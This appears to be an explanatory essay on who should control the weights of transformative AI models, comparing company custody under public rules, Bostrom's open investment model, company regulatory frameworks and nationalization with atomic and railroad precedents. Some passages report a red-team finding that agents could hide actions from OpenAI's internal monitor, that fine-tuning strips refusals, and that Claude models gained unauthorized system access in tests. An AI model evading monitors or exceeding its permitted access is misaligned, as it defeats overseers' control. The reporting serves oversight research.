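# Who should control the weights of transformative AI models

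## What model weights are and what it means to control them

Model weights are the numbers that a computer adjusts while training an AI model. A large model contains hundreds of billions of them, and together they determine how it responds to a user's input. Developers store the weights as a file, and anyone with that file and suitable chips can run the model. Control of the weights therefore matters to governments as well as to the companies that own them. Private companies hold the weights of most frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time. If one of these models became able to shift military, economic or political power on a large scale, its developer might keep the weights under public rules. Control might also pass to the state, a nonprofit or public owner, an escrow agent, an international body, or anyone who wanted a copy.

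### How training produces the file

Today's language models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. At the start of training, the weights are random and the output is noise. The training software feeds the network an example, measures the error *L* in its output, and changes each weight *w* to *w* − η(∂*L*/∂*w*), where ∂*L*/∂*w* is how fast the error grows as *w* grows and η is a small step size. After many repetitions, the weights encode grammar, facts and programming skill that nobody wrote in by hand.

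This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In a second stage, post-training, developers use narrower data and graded feedback to make the model useful and to make it refuse certain requests. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

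The next person who gets the file avoids almost all of that cost. A RAND (2024) study of how to protect weights from theft singled them out from a developer's other assets because they combine the results of its computing power, data and algorithmic work. To use a finished model, someone with the weights needs only the computing power to run it and the architecture, which is the layout of the network into which the numbers fit. An expert might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. Reported training costs for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, two leading models of 2023, were $78 million and nearly $200 million. RAND estimated that running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

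Model weights can be run on ordinary data-centre equipment. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a team that ran a model from the Chinese GLM series on four Nvidia B200 chips, which cloud companies rent out by the hour. Version 5.2 of GLM has 753 billion parameters. At the four-bit precision the team used, a model of that size takes up roughly 400 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that serving and retraining the largest models still takes substantial computing power and skill. The number of copies a holder can run at once also depends on how many chips it has, so a thief with four chips gets the model's abilities but can do only a small fraction of the work with it that its developer can.

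Anyone who obtains a model's weights can remove most of its safeguards. Filters on dangerous requests, account checks and monitoring are separate software, which a new holder can leave out. Trained refusals are stored in the weights, but more training can undo them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough. Researchers have also tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models in ways that are hard to reverse, but the best of these methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

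Closed models share some of this weakness. *The Open-Weight Paradox* also cites an experiment in which researchers carried out the same attack on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through paid access to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. But a company that hosts the fine-tuning can inspect the job and close the account, and it can do neither when someone fine-tunes a private copy.

The one valuable thing the file leaves out is the knowledge of how to build the next model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, observe that a developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, while its techniques are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Between 2012 and 2023, improvements in such techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. If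 a government took the weights but lost the staff, the model's former developers could probably soon build a better one.

### The separate powers

Control is the power to decide what happens to the weights, and it comes apart into at least six powers:

- to possess the file, or the cryptographic keys that unlock it, which is custody;
- to run the model, and to decide who else may run it and for what;
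- to modify it by further training;
- to copy the file for someone else, or release it to the public;
- to delete it;
- to take the income it earns.

A regulator can hold some forms of control over a model without having a copy of its weights. *Policy Approaches*, from a 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, describes a "structured access" regime that would set separate rules for who may run a model, fine-tune it or build it into other products.

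Release and deletion differ from the other powers because weights are so easy to copy. A developer can release a model's weights at any time but can never undo the release, and the power to delete weights is useful only while its holder knows where every copy is. The French company Mistral AI published one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that NTIA's *Background* describes as existing to evade control by any one party. Weights that anyone can download are usually called open weights. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models in September 2026 were Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash.

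Ordinary commercial hosting already divides these powers. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in rented hardware, explains that a developer that rents chips from a cloud company keeps control of the software but gives up physical control of the machines. The weights then sit in the chips' memory for long periods, exposed to the people who run the data center.

OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft, its largest cloud partner, divides control much further. Microsoft tells customers of its Azure cloud that it hosts OpenAI's models in its own environment and that the models do not interact with any service OpenAI runs. Microsoft screens the traffic for abuse and can limit a customer's access. A customer can fine-tune a model on its own data. Only that customer can use the resulting version, and the customer can delete it at any time. OpenAI does not see the customer's prompts.

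The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft allocates the remaining powers. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced in October, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of the company and had rights to its models, including the weights, through 2032. A new provision let OpenAI release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria, which suggests that OpenAI had not previously held the release power entirely alone. An amendment Microsoft (2026) announced in April made its licence non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell through any cloud. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, up to a cap, through 2030. Control of the weights is therefore divided even for a well-known commercial product, and anyone proposing to change who controls them has to specify which powers they mean.

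### Capability thresholds and transformative models

Most proposals for a new controller would take effect only when models reach some level of ability. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which different rules or a different controller apply. The thresholds now in use are fairly narrow. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, has one for models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate-level technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons. A higher one covers models that could stand in for the few world-leading specialists able to design new weapons of this kind. Frameworks like this one were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the policy research institute GovAI. Rule-makers may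 also use something easier to measure than ability instead, such as the amount of computation used in training, but they then risk covering harmless models.

A model has transformative capability if it can shift military, economic or political power on a large scale. This depends partly on who else has the model. It could upset a military balance if only one government had it, but would leave that balance roughly intact if every rival had it too. Transformative capability is therefore hard to test for by examining the model alone.

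Anthropic's policy comes nearest with its threshold for automated research. This covers systems that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could bring "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". The policy lists energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, which it considers easier to assess. It will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress runs at twice the earlier rate and automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. Anthropic can therefore judge largely from its own staffing and results whether a threshold concerned with the global balance of power has been met.

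Private contracts can also contain thresholds. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft's exclusive rights were to last until artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived, and an expert panel had to verify any announcement of AGI by OpenAI. The companies ended the exclusivity six months later without waiting for AGI.

One reason that crossing a transformative threshold might justify a new controller is that theft and misuse do more harm as a model becomes more capable. Anthropic's recommendations to the industry reflect this. At the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. At the automated-research threshold, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not significantly increase their chances of causing a catastrophe by using the product or stolen weights. A company that can protect an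 ordinary chatbot may be unable to meet that standard.

The other reason is that a more powerful model also gives its rightful holder more power. At the same threshold, the policy calls for internal controls strong enough to restrain employees "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, but by making them it acknowledges that its own chief executive is a possible risk. Both reasons apply to any custodian, including a state, so they support closer control of the weights but do not settle who should have it.

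### What each proposal would move

Release licensing and compulsory licensing have similar names but opposite effects on the release power. Under release licensing, a developer needs government approval before it deploys or exports a model, so the state can block a developer that wants to share its model. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a version called "approval regulation", modelled mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the Trump administration's handling of frontier models in 2026, which included an export order against Anthropic, as a de facto licensing system. A compulsory licence requires an owner to let others use its technology, usually for a set payment, so the state can use one to overrule a developer that does not want to share its model.

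The main proposals differ in which powers they move and who receives them.

| Proposal | Powers that move | New holder | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company custody under public rules | A veto over release, and sometimes conditions on running the model | A regulator | The file, modification, deletion and income |
| State custody by nationalization (transfer to state ownership or operation) | All six | A government agency or state-owned company | Nothing, or a contract to operate the model |
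| Soft nationalization (growing state control over a company that stays private) | Much of the say over who runs the model and who gets copies | The government, through contracts, security rules and orders | The file and most of the income |
| Nonprofit or public ownership | The right to appoint the people who decide, and some or all of the income | A nonprofit board, a trust or public shareholders | Daily custody and operation |
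| Escrow | Possession of the file or its keys, and release on agreed conditions | A third party, or several key holders who must act together | Usually the income, and use on the agreed terms |
| International custody | Possession, and the say over running and release | A body that several states set up | Whatever the states agree to leave it |
| Compulsory licence | The right to refuse others the use of the model | Licensees, on terms the state sets | Its own copy and a set payment |
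| Open release | Possession, running, modification and copying | Anyone | Its own copy and income from services, with no power of recall |

The proposals can overlap. A nonprofit could own a company that operates under release licensing, and a state could compel a licence for its own agencies without moving the original file. A developer that hands over a file, unlike one whose factory is seized, still has the original. For a state, an escrow agent or an international body to have exclusive custody, the developer therefore has to delete every copy it still has, and the new custodian needs some way to check that it did.

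## Leaving the weights with the companies under public rules

The least disruptive arrangement is to leave the weights with the developer, while the state sets the conditions under which the company may train, run and release the model. Nobody has to build an institution to hold the weights or check that every other copy has been deleted, and the current model stays with the people who know how to build the next one.

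Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes the companies' own case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the danger of AI depends heavily on what safeguards its builders add, how carefully they train it, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. Since a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, he thinks a careful company does more good at the frontier than outside it. Such a company can publish safety techniques for others to adopt and use its standards to compete for staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies then take much more interest in that practice. The evidence for this "Race to the Top" is mostly his own experience. He also concedes that it works best for a company in the lead, and such a company speeds up the whole field.

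Adam Thierer's argument against state ownership does not depend on companies being careful. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he describes markets as a process of discovery in which firms try competing ideas and the bad ones fail. Under state ownership, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical solutions to develop. Thierer also objects to "soft" forms of state ownership, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed 50 percent public stake in large AI companies, and sees a threat to free speech as well as to innovation. He prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation.

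This is a good argument about ordinary products, where investors bear most of the losses from a failed experiment. It is weaker for a model whose failure could kill people who never bought it. It is also an argument for competition rather than for private custody itself, so it is much weaker if one company gets far ahead.

### Bostrom's open global investment model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to design a form of private custody that would hold up even then. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) starts with one or more companies that sell shares to investors worldwide, including individuals, pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and foreign governments. Even rival powers could invest, perhaps up to a cap such as 20 percent for any one country.

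The host government, presumably the United States, then promises not to nationalize the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell. Ideally, it writes these promises into law and treaties. It keeps its ordinary power to regulate, so it could still block an unsafe product, screen technical staff for espionage risks, or halt work on more advanced models until the company met certain standards.

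Investors might not believe the promises, so Bostrom suggests ways to make them harder to break. The company could place data centers and intellectual property, including model weights, in several countries. It could also give *M* countries a cryptographic key each, which they would use to send regular signed messages to its American data centers. The centers would run only while at least *N* of those countries kept sending messages. No single country could shut the centers down, but enough countries together could if the US government seized the company.

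In the single-company version, the government would also subsidise the chosen firm, hinder its competitors and waive antitrust law so that the firm could buy them. Bostrom favours neither this version nor the one with several companies. In both, wide shareholding gives powerful people at home a reason to oppose seizure, and gives rival states a share of the profits, which weakens their incentive to race. Bostrom regards the present market as a rough approximation of the model. The market has since moved a little closer to it, because Anthropic has filed the registration document for a public share sale (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

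Bostrom compares the fairness of private ownership and nationalization using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 when one person has everything. The formula is *G* = 1 − 2*B*, where *B* is the area under a curve showing what fraction of the total the poorest part of the population owns. If only Americans, who are 4.2 percent of humanity, hold stakes in a nationalized project, and hold them equally, the curve stays at zero until the last 4.2 percent of people. *B* is then half of 0.042, and *G* is about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, which makes private ownership slightly more equal by this measure than an equally owned American project.

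The comparison works better for profits than for control. Bostrom's example includes founder shares with 1,000 votes each and ordinary shares with one. If founder shares made up only 1 percent of the total and ordinary shares the rest, the founders would cast 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom's vote numbers are only illustrative, and he would like both votes and profits to be widely spread. Still, whoever held most of the votes would have the power to run or release the weights.

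Company control under public rules does better on Bostrom's other criteria. It relies on existing property law and private money, while a state project would need enormous public funding and the cooperation of reluctant staff and investors. It also leaves two centers of power, company and government, that can check each other. Bostrom contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, which was so secret that Harry Truman learned of it only after becoming president. The claimed benefit for international rivalry is modest. China would have somewhat less reason to hurry than if it faced a US government project, but it might still build its own models, especially if Washington restricted exports of the best American ones.

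The hardest problem for this approach is that ordinary rulemaking could not keep up if AI began to improve very quickly, as Bostrom accepts. The government might then need representatives inside the company, a standing oversight board or a formal partnership, which would start to resemble soft nationalization. The protections against seizure also have drawbacks. They would obstruct a government whether its reason for taking over was good or bad, and storing weights abroad creates more places to steal them from.

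### Approval, audits and rules for the firm

Bostrom leaves the content of the public rules largely open. *Certified Safe* proposes one candidate, release licensing, which requires companies to get approval before releasing a model. Licensing prevents harm that fines could only punish afterwards, but it doesn't cover a company's use of a model in its own research, which can begin long before the model is sold. Audits can cover that period. An outside reviewer regularly inspects the company's safeguards, records and internal use of its models, whether or not it is about to release anything.

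A third approach regulates the developer as a whole. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives several reasons why individual models are poor targets for rules. Developers change their models' weights almost weekly. Thresholds based on a model's characteristics go out of date and gradually cover smaller firms as models once at the frontier become ordinary. Many thresholds also missed the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier but owed their abilities to extra post-training. A rule for the firm can cover its security and research practices and every model it develops, including those it uses only internally.

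Ball doubts that a central government regulator could adapt fast enough and proposes certified private governance instead. The government would authorise and oversee several private bodies. A developer could opt in to one of these bodies, which would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the law would protect the developer from tort liability (civil suits for damages) when customers misused its models. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance.

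Competition might also reward the most lenient body, and Ball includes safeguards against this. Because the scheme is voluntary, the most reckless developer can stay out. It would then face ordinary lawsuits, but these come after the harm, and damages for a catastrophe could exceed what any company could pay. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts a growing role for private reviewers, but only if the government approves them and always keeps the authority to act when they fail.

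### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

The two companies published federal frameworks eight days apart in June 2026 and disagreed about that authority. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to be evaluated before public release by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. If it missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI would also require security for unreleased weights and regular outside assessments of how much AI was speeding up AI development.

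Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a risk report every six months, and an independent evaluator with access to the unredacted version would publish a review of it.

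| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model? | CAISI, before public release | The developer, with an independent evaluator |
| What do outsiders check regularly? | Compliance, once a year, plus technical assessments | The risk reports and the safeguards behind them |
| Can government block a model? | No | Yes, under several possible designs |
| What happens to state laws on the same risks? | Federal law replaces them | Federal law replaces them only if it is at least as strong as the framework |

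Under one of Anthropic's options, an agency could act if an assessment found that a company's models "pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with safeguards in place. It could also act if the required reports were missing, or if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access. The agency could fine the company, forbid further releases until the company fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

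Anthropic does not quantify "significant". It recommends defining the size of the harm in line with California's SB 53, which sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. One of its suggested limits would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, so a block on these grounds would depend on a finding by the developer or its evaluator.

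The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in a critique of OpenAI's blueprint, treats the power to block as the sharpest difference between the companies and observes that most of what OpenAI's regime needs to function does not yet exist. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's plan would bring new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. When a later Anthropic draft bill leaked, Mowshowitz judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

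CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules through June 2026, finds that modest bills that matched what companies already did became law, while the most demanding bills stalled. Such laws can stop a company from abandoning its safeguards, but they add little if those safeguards were already inadequate.

### How the companies have performed as custodians

Some internal safeguards were inadequate in 2026. For a review published that October by METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the July version of the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks, had no monitoring when the work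 began. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026), the pair also found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their recent actions from the monitor. Another flaw could in principle have let OpenAI's coding agents bypass their restrictions and do anything the user running them could do.

OpenAI replied that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, though METR had not checked the fixes. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI says it now monitors all reinforcement learning runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The company deserves some credit for allowing an outside test and acting on the results. But it had been relying on a monitor with these vulnerabilities, and no law required the test that found them.

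The other review concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that severe and pervasive misalignment in its models was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it did neither.

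Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. This matters a great deal for transformative models, because limited capability is the one protection they are certain to lack.

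METR had much deeper access for its next study of the company. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Readers cannot easily judge this for themselves, because METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That reason may be sound, but the redactions fit poorly with Anthropic's own framework, under which the public should be able to reach a similar conclusion about risk from a company's published reports.

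Anthropic had begun making changes before these reviews appeared. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company admitted "a failure of operational security" after Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It has since started working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee.

### Whether a company can slow down alone

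Even with better monitoring, companies face commercial pressure to keep developing models. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

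The delay probably had little effect on AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The figure is far below six weeks largely because Anthropic delayed only a training run and continued its other research. The estimate also leaves out the company's security gains, which could have made the delay worthwhile even if it did not postpone dangerous capabilities at all.

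The main objection to private custody is that competing firms cannot restrain themselves on their own. A company that stops to add safeguards loses revenue and staff to one that does not, and the world gets the dangerous model anyway, perhaps from a less careful developer. Bostrom acknowledges this when he discusses the version of his model with several companies. A single company would have more room to pause, but it would also hold far more power.

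Defenders of private custody reply that a rule can slow every company at once, so that none falls behind by being careful. Amodei now proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly stronger model to improve later ones. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that the longer period, if it applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a binding rule could slow automation far more than one company postponing a training run.

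Amodei also wants the government to be able to block internal training and use as well as commercial releases, which goes further than Anthropic's June framework. Lifland agrees, despite expecting bitter disputes over individual decisions, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

The two disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and opposes a general pause because an authoritarian state might then build the technology first. Lifland expects safety to require many years of slower development, and therefore thinks an agreement with China is necessary. An American law cannot bind Chinese developers, and Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them. Any longer delay would give up the American lead, whether private companies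 or the US government held the weights.

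## Moving the weights to the state

If competing companies cannot slow down alone, a government could put their frontier work into a single project with no domestic rival. The state would hold the weights itself or through a contractor, and officials would decide who could run them. National-security hawks, a former technology executive and a left-wing journalist have all proposed something like this. They disagree about what the state should pay and whether it needs to own the models.

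### Who wants a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast. In *IV. The Project* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running a project to build AGI and then superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The leading developers would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would pay for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He thinks this could happen without literal nationalization. The developers might form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies, and deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does.

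His main concerns are theft of the weights and private command of superintelligence. He thinks no private company could withstand a full Chinese espionage effort without vetting, monitoring and physical protection that only the state can supply. He also expects superintelligence to be such a powerful weapon that no chief executive should command it. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained armed governments, but companies face no comparable checks.

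The argument from theft supports state protection of the weights more than state control, since intelligence agencies could guard a data center while the company kept deciding how to use the model. The argument from command does support state control. But courts and legislatures work slowly, and Aschenbrenner expects the project to face life-or-death decisions in a situation that changes every week. He is not confident that a government would handle those decisions competently, but he is confident that startups would do worse.

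The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* made a similar project its top recommendation. The commission, an advisory body, asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, it defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. A member of the commission told Axios (2025) that the project would run through contracts with AI companies. Such contracts could leave the weights with the companies, so the comparison with the Manhattan Project was more about money and urgency than about who holds the weights.

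Charles Jennings, a former chief executive of an AI company, wanted the state to own the most advanced AI models. His 2023 essay *There's Only One Way To Control AI* proposes a federal "Humane AI Commission" to control them, like the commission President Truman put in charge of atomic energy. Jennings rejects a pause because China would gain from it, and ordinary regulation because Congress is too slow and nobody understands how the models work. He had full access to the code and data of an image-recognition system and still could not explain how it had linked a boy's photograph to one of his father. Ownership would let his commission stop a model quickly, but its experts would understand the model no better than its developers had.

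In October 2026, the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued from the left for nationalization. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not own. After some readers took this for a bailout, Ackerman (2026) clarified in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing. He would use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. However, the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property.

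Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose that the state take over the companies if investors lose faith in them, which is also when they would be cheapest. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) opposes nationalization altogether, arguing that companies build AI to cheapen labor and concentrate power, and that a change of owner would not alter that.

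Some AI executives take the prospect of nationalization seriously. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in an online session in early 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". He added that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory, and that he favored a close partnership between governments and companies. In the same session, a developer asked OpenAI's head of national security partnerships whether its contracts would oblige it to give the Pentagon access to an AGI. She said they would not, because OpenAI controlled which models it deployed.

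### The atomic precedent

The US atomic program after World War II is more informative about custody than the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and is the usual model for these proposals. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), led by five civilians whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. At the start of 1947, the AEC took over the plants, laboratories, equipment and staff that the Army had assembled. The act made the AEC the only lawful owner of fissionable material, such as plutonium, and of nearly all the plants that could make it. The act also made information about bombs and reactors secret by default.

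The AEC owned the plants but left most of the work to contractors. The University of California ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford. *To whom does the world belong* (2024), an essay that draws on Jennings's proposal, presents this as the attraction of the model, since the state can have the final say over a technology without operating it.

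At first the AEC kept the bombs too, and in 1948 Truman refused the military's request for custody. Early bombs had a removable nuclear core, so the armed forces could store the casings while the AEC kept the cores elsewhere. But in April 1951, during the Korean War, Truman transferred nine cores to the Air Force. President Eisenhower transferred many more, and by the early 1960s the military held most of the stockpile. Newer weapons had the core sealed inside, which made separate storage impossible.

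Civilians could gradually lose custody of a transformative model in a similar way. In a crisis, any delay in getting a weapon looks dangerous, and afterwards the armed forces have little reason to give it back. Truman did not need a new law, because the 1946 act already let the president order weapons delivered to the military.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and own civilian reactors under AEC licences, although the government owned the fuel until 1964. The National Interest (2025) credits this framework with helping America lead in both commercial and military nuclear technology. OODA Loop, a technology news and analysis site, calls the AEC a cautionary tale against nationalization and prefers lightly regulated market experiments. Both accounts favor an eventual return to private industry. The AEC both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress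 gave the two tasks to separate agencies in 1974. An agency that built frontier models and also judged their safety would have the same conflict of interest.

However, the precedent is a poor guide to taking over an AI company. The government already owned the bomb program in 1946, so Congress could move it from one part of the state to another without paying shareholders or cutting off customers. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, Poneman (2024) finds that the analogy between AI and atomic fission "breaks down rather quickly", though he thinks some institutions that grew out of the Manhattan Project could still help.

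Uranium also differs from model weights because nobody can copy it and inspectors can measure how much a plant produces. The AEC could control the bomb largely because it controlled a scarce material. The closest equivalent for AI is the supply of advanced chips.

### The railroads, 1917 to 1920

Federal control of the railroads in the First World War is a better precedent for the takeover itself, because the railroads were private companies with customers. By late 1917 war traffic had jammed the eastern lines, and the companies had failed to clear them through voluntary cooperation. President Wilson took control of most of the network on 28 December, using a wartime power that Congress had granted the year before. He put Treasury Secretary William McAdoo in charge of the Railroad Administration, which pooled equipment, rerouted freight and ordered about 100,000 freight cars and 1,930 locomotives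 to standard designs. Experienced railroad managers continued to run most of the lines.

The shareholders kept their shares and the companies kept title to their property. In effect, the government rented it. The Federal Control Act of 1918 authorised a yearly payment *C* to each company, equal to its average operating income *I* in the three years to June 1917:

*C* = (*I*₁ + *I*₂ + *I*₃) / 3

The act also required the government to return the railroads within 21 months of a peace treaty. McAdoo asked for five more years, and the unions campaigned for permanent public ownership. Congress agreed to neither, and the companies got their railroads back on 1 March 1920. Federal control had cost taxpayers more than $1 billion.

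The payment formula would greatly undervalue an AI developer. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was on course for its first profitable quarter, with revenue at an annual rate of nearly $47 billion, 47 times the level of early 2025. Its average profit over the previous three years would be negative, although investors value the company for what it may earn later. To pay a fair price, a government would have to estimate the company's future profits, which would be difficult if it were taking over the technology because nobody could predict its effects.

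Returning the property would be harder too. A locomotive in 1920 did much the same job as it had in 1917, but a model returned after two years would be far behind the frontier. The government could also keep a copy, and the company would have no good way to check that officials had deleted it. The peace treaty gave Congress a natural point to end federal control. A state that took over a transformative model to guard against theft or misuse might never reach one, because those dangers would last as long as the model was useful.

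### What would have to move

Officials taking over a developer would first have to find every copy of the weights. A commercial model runs in many data centers, some owned by cloud companies, and other firms may have rights to it. If the government took only OpenAI's copy, for instance, Microsoft could keep running the model under its licence. An effective order would have to cover hosts and licensees as well, and forbid copying or deleting the weights while officials made an inventory.

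The government could easily move the weights to its own building, but it would need enough chips there to run the model. Taking control of the data centers where the model already runs would be simpler. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that the Defense Production Act might let a president reserve so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would have much the same result as nationalization without any change of ownership. But lawyers dispute whether a president could do this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

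With only the weights and chips, the state could run the model but would struggle to improve it. It would also need the training code, the data, the graded tasks for reinforcement learning, the records of past experiments, and the filters and monitoring software.

The staff would be the hardest part to move. *Soft Nationalization* (2024), by Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis, describes a fictional full takeover in 2035 of a biotechnology startup whose AI system can design viruses to target particular ethnic groups. The government buys all the shares at their current value and becomes the employer of all the staff. It requires key researchers to get security clearances and restricts where they can travel and work. The company becomes part of a national AI agency, only the government may use the technology, and a new law bans private research into similar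 methods.

Those steps would be much harder at a large developer. Researchers there receive much of their pay in shares, so a buyout would remove one of their main reasons to stay. US security clearances are normally open only to citizens, and frontier developers employ many foreigners. Cheng and Katzke note that forcing key staff to work for the government would amount to conscription. They add that at companies such as Google, the frontier laboratory is closely tied to the rest of the business.

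The government could avoid some of these problems by hiring the developer as a contractor, as the AEC did with General Electric. Staff would keep their employer and could earn more than civil servants. The contractor would also keep much of the practical control, because its engineers would know the models far better than the officials supervising them. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that his version would give companies an unusually large role for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies make parts for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead proposes a partnership between companies and allied states led by the US. According to that paper, the partnership would probably be less secure than a purely national project but less threatening to other countries.

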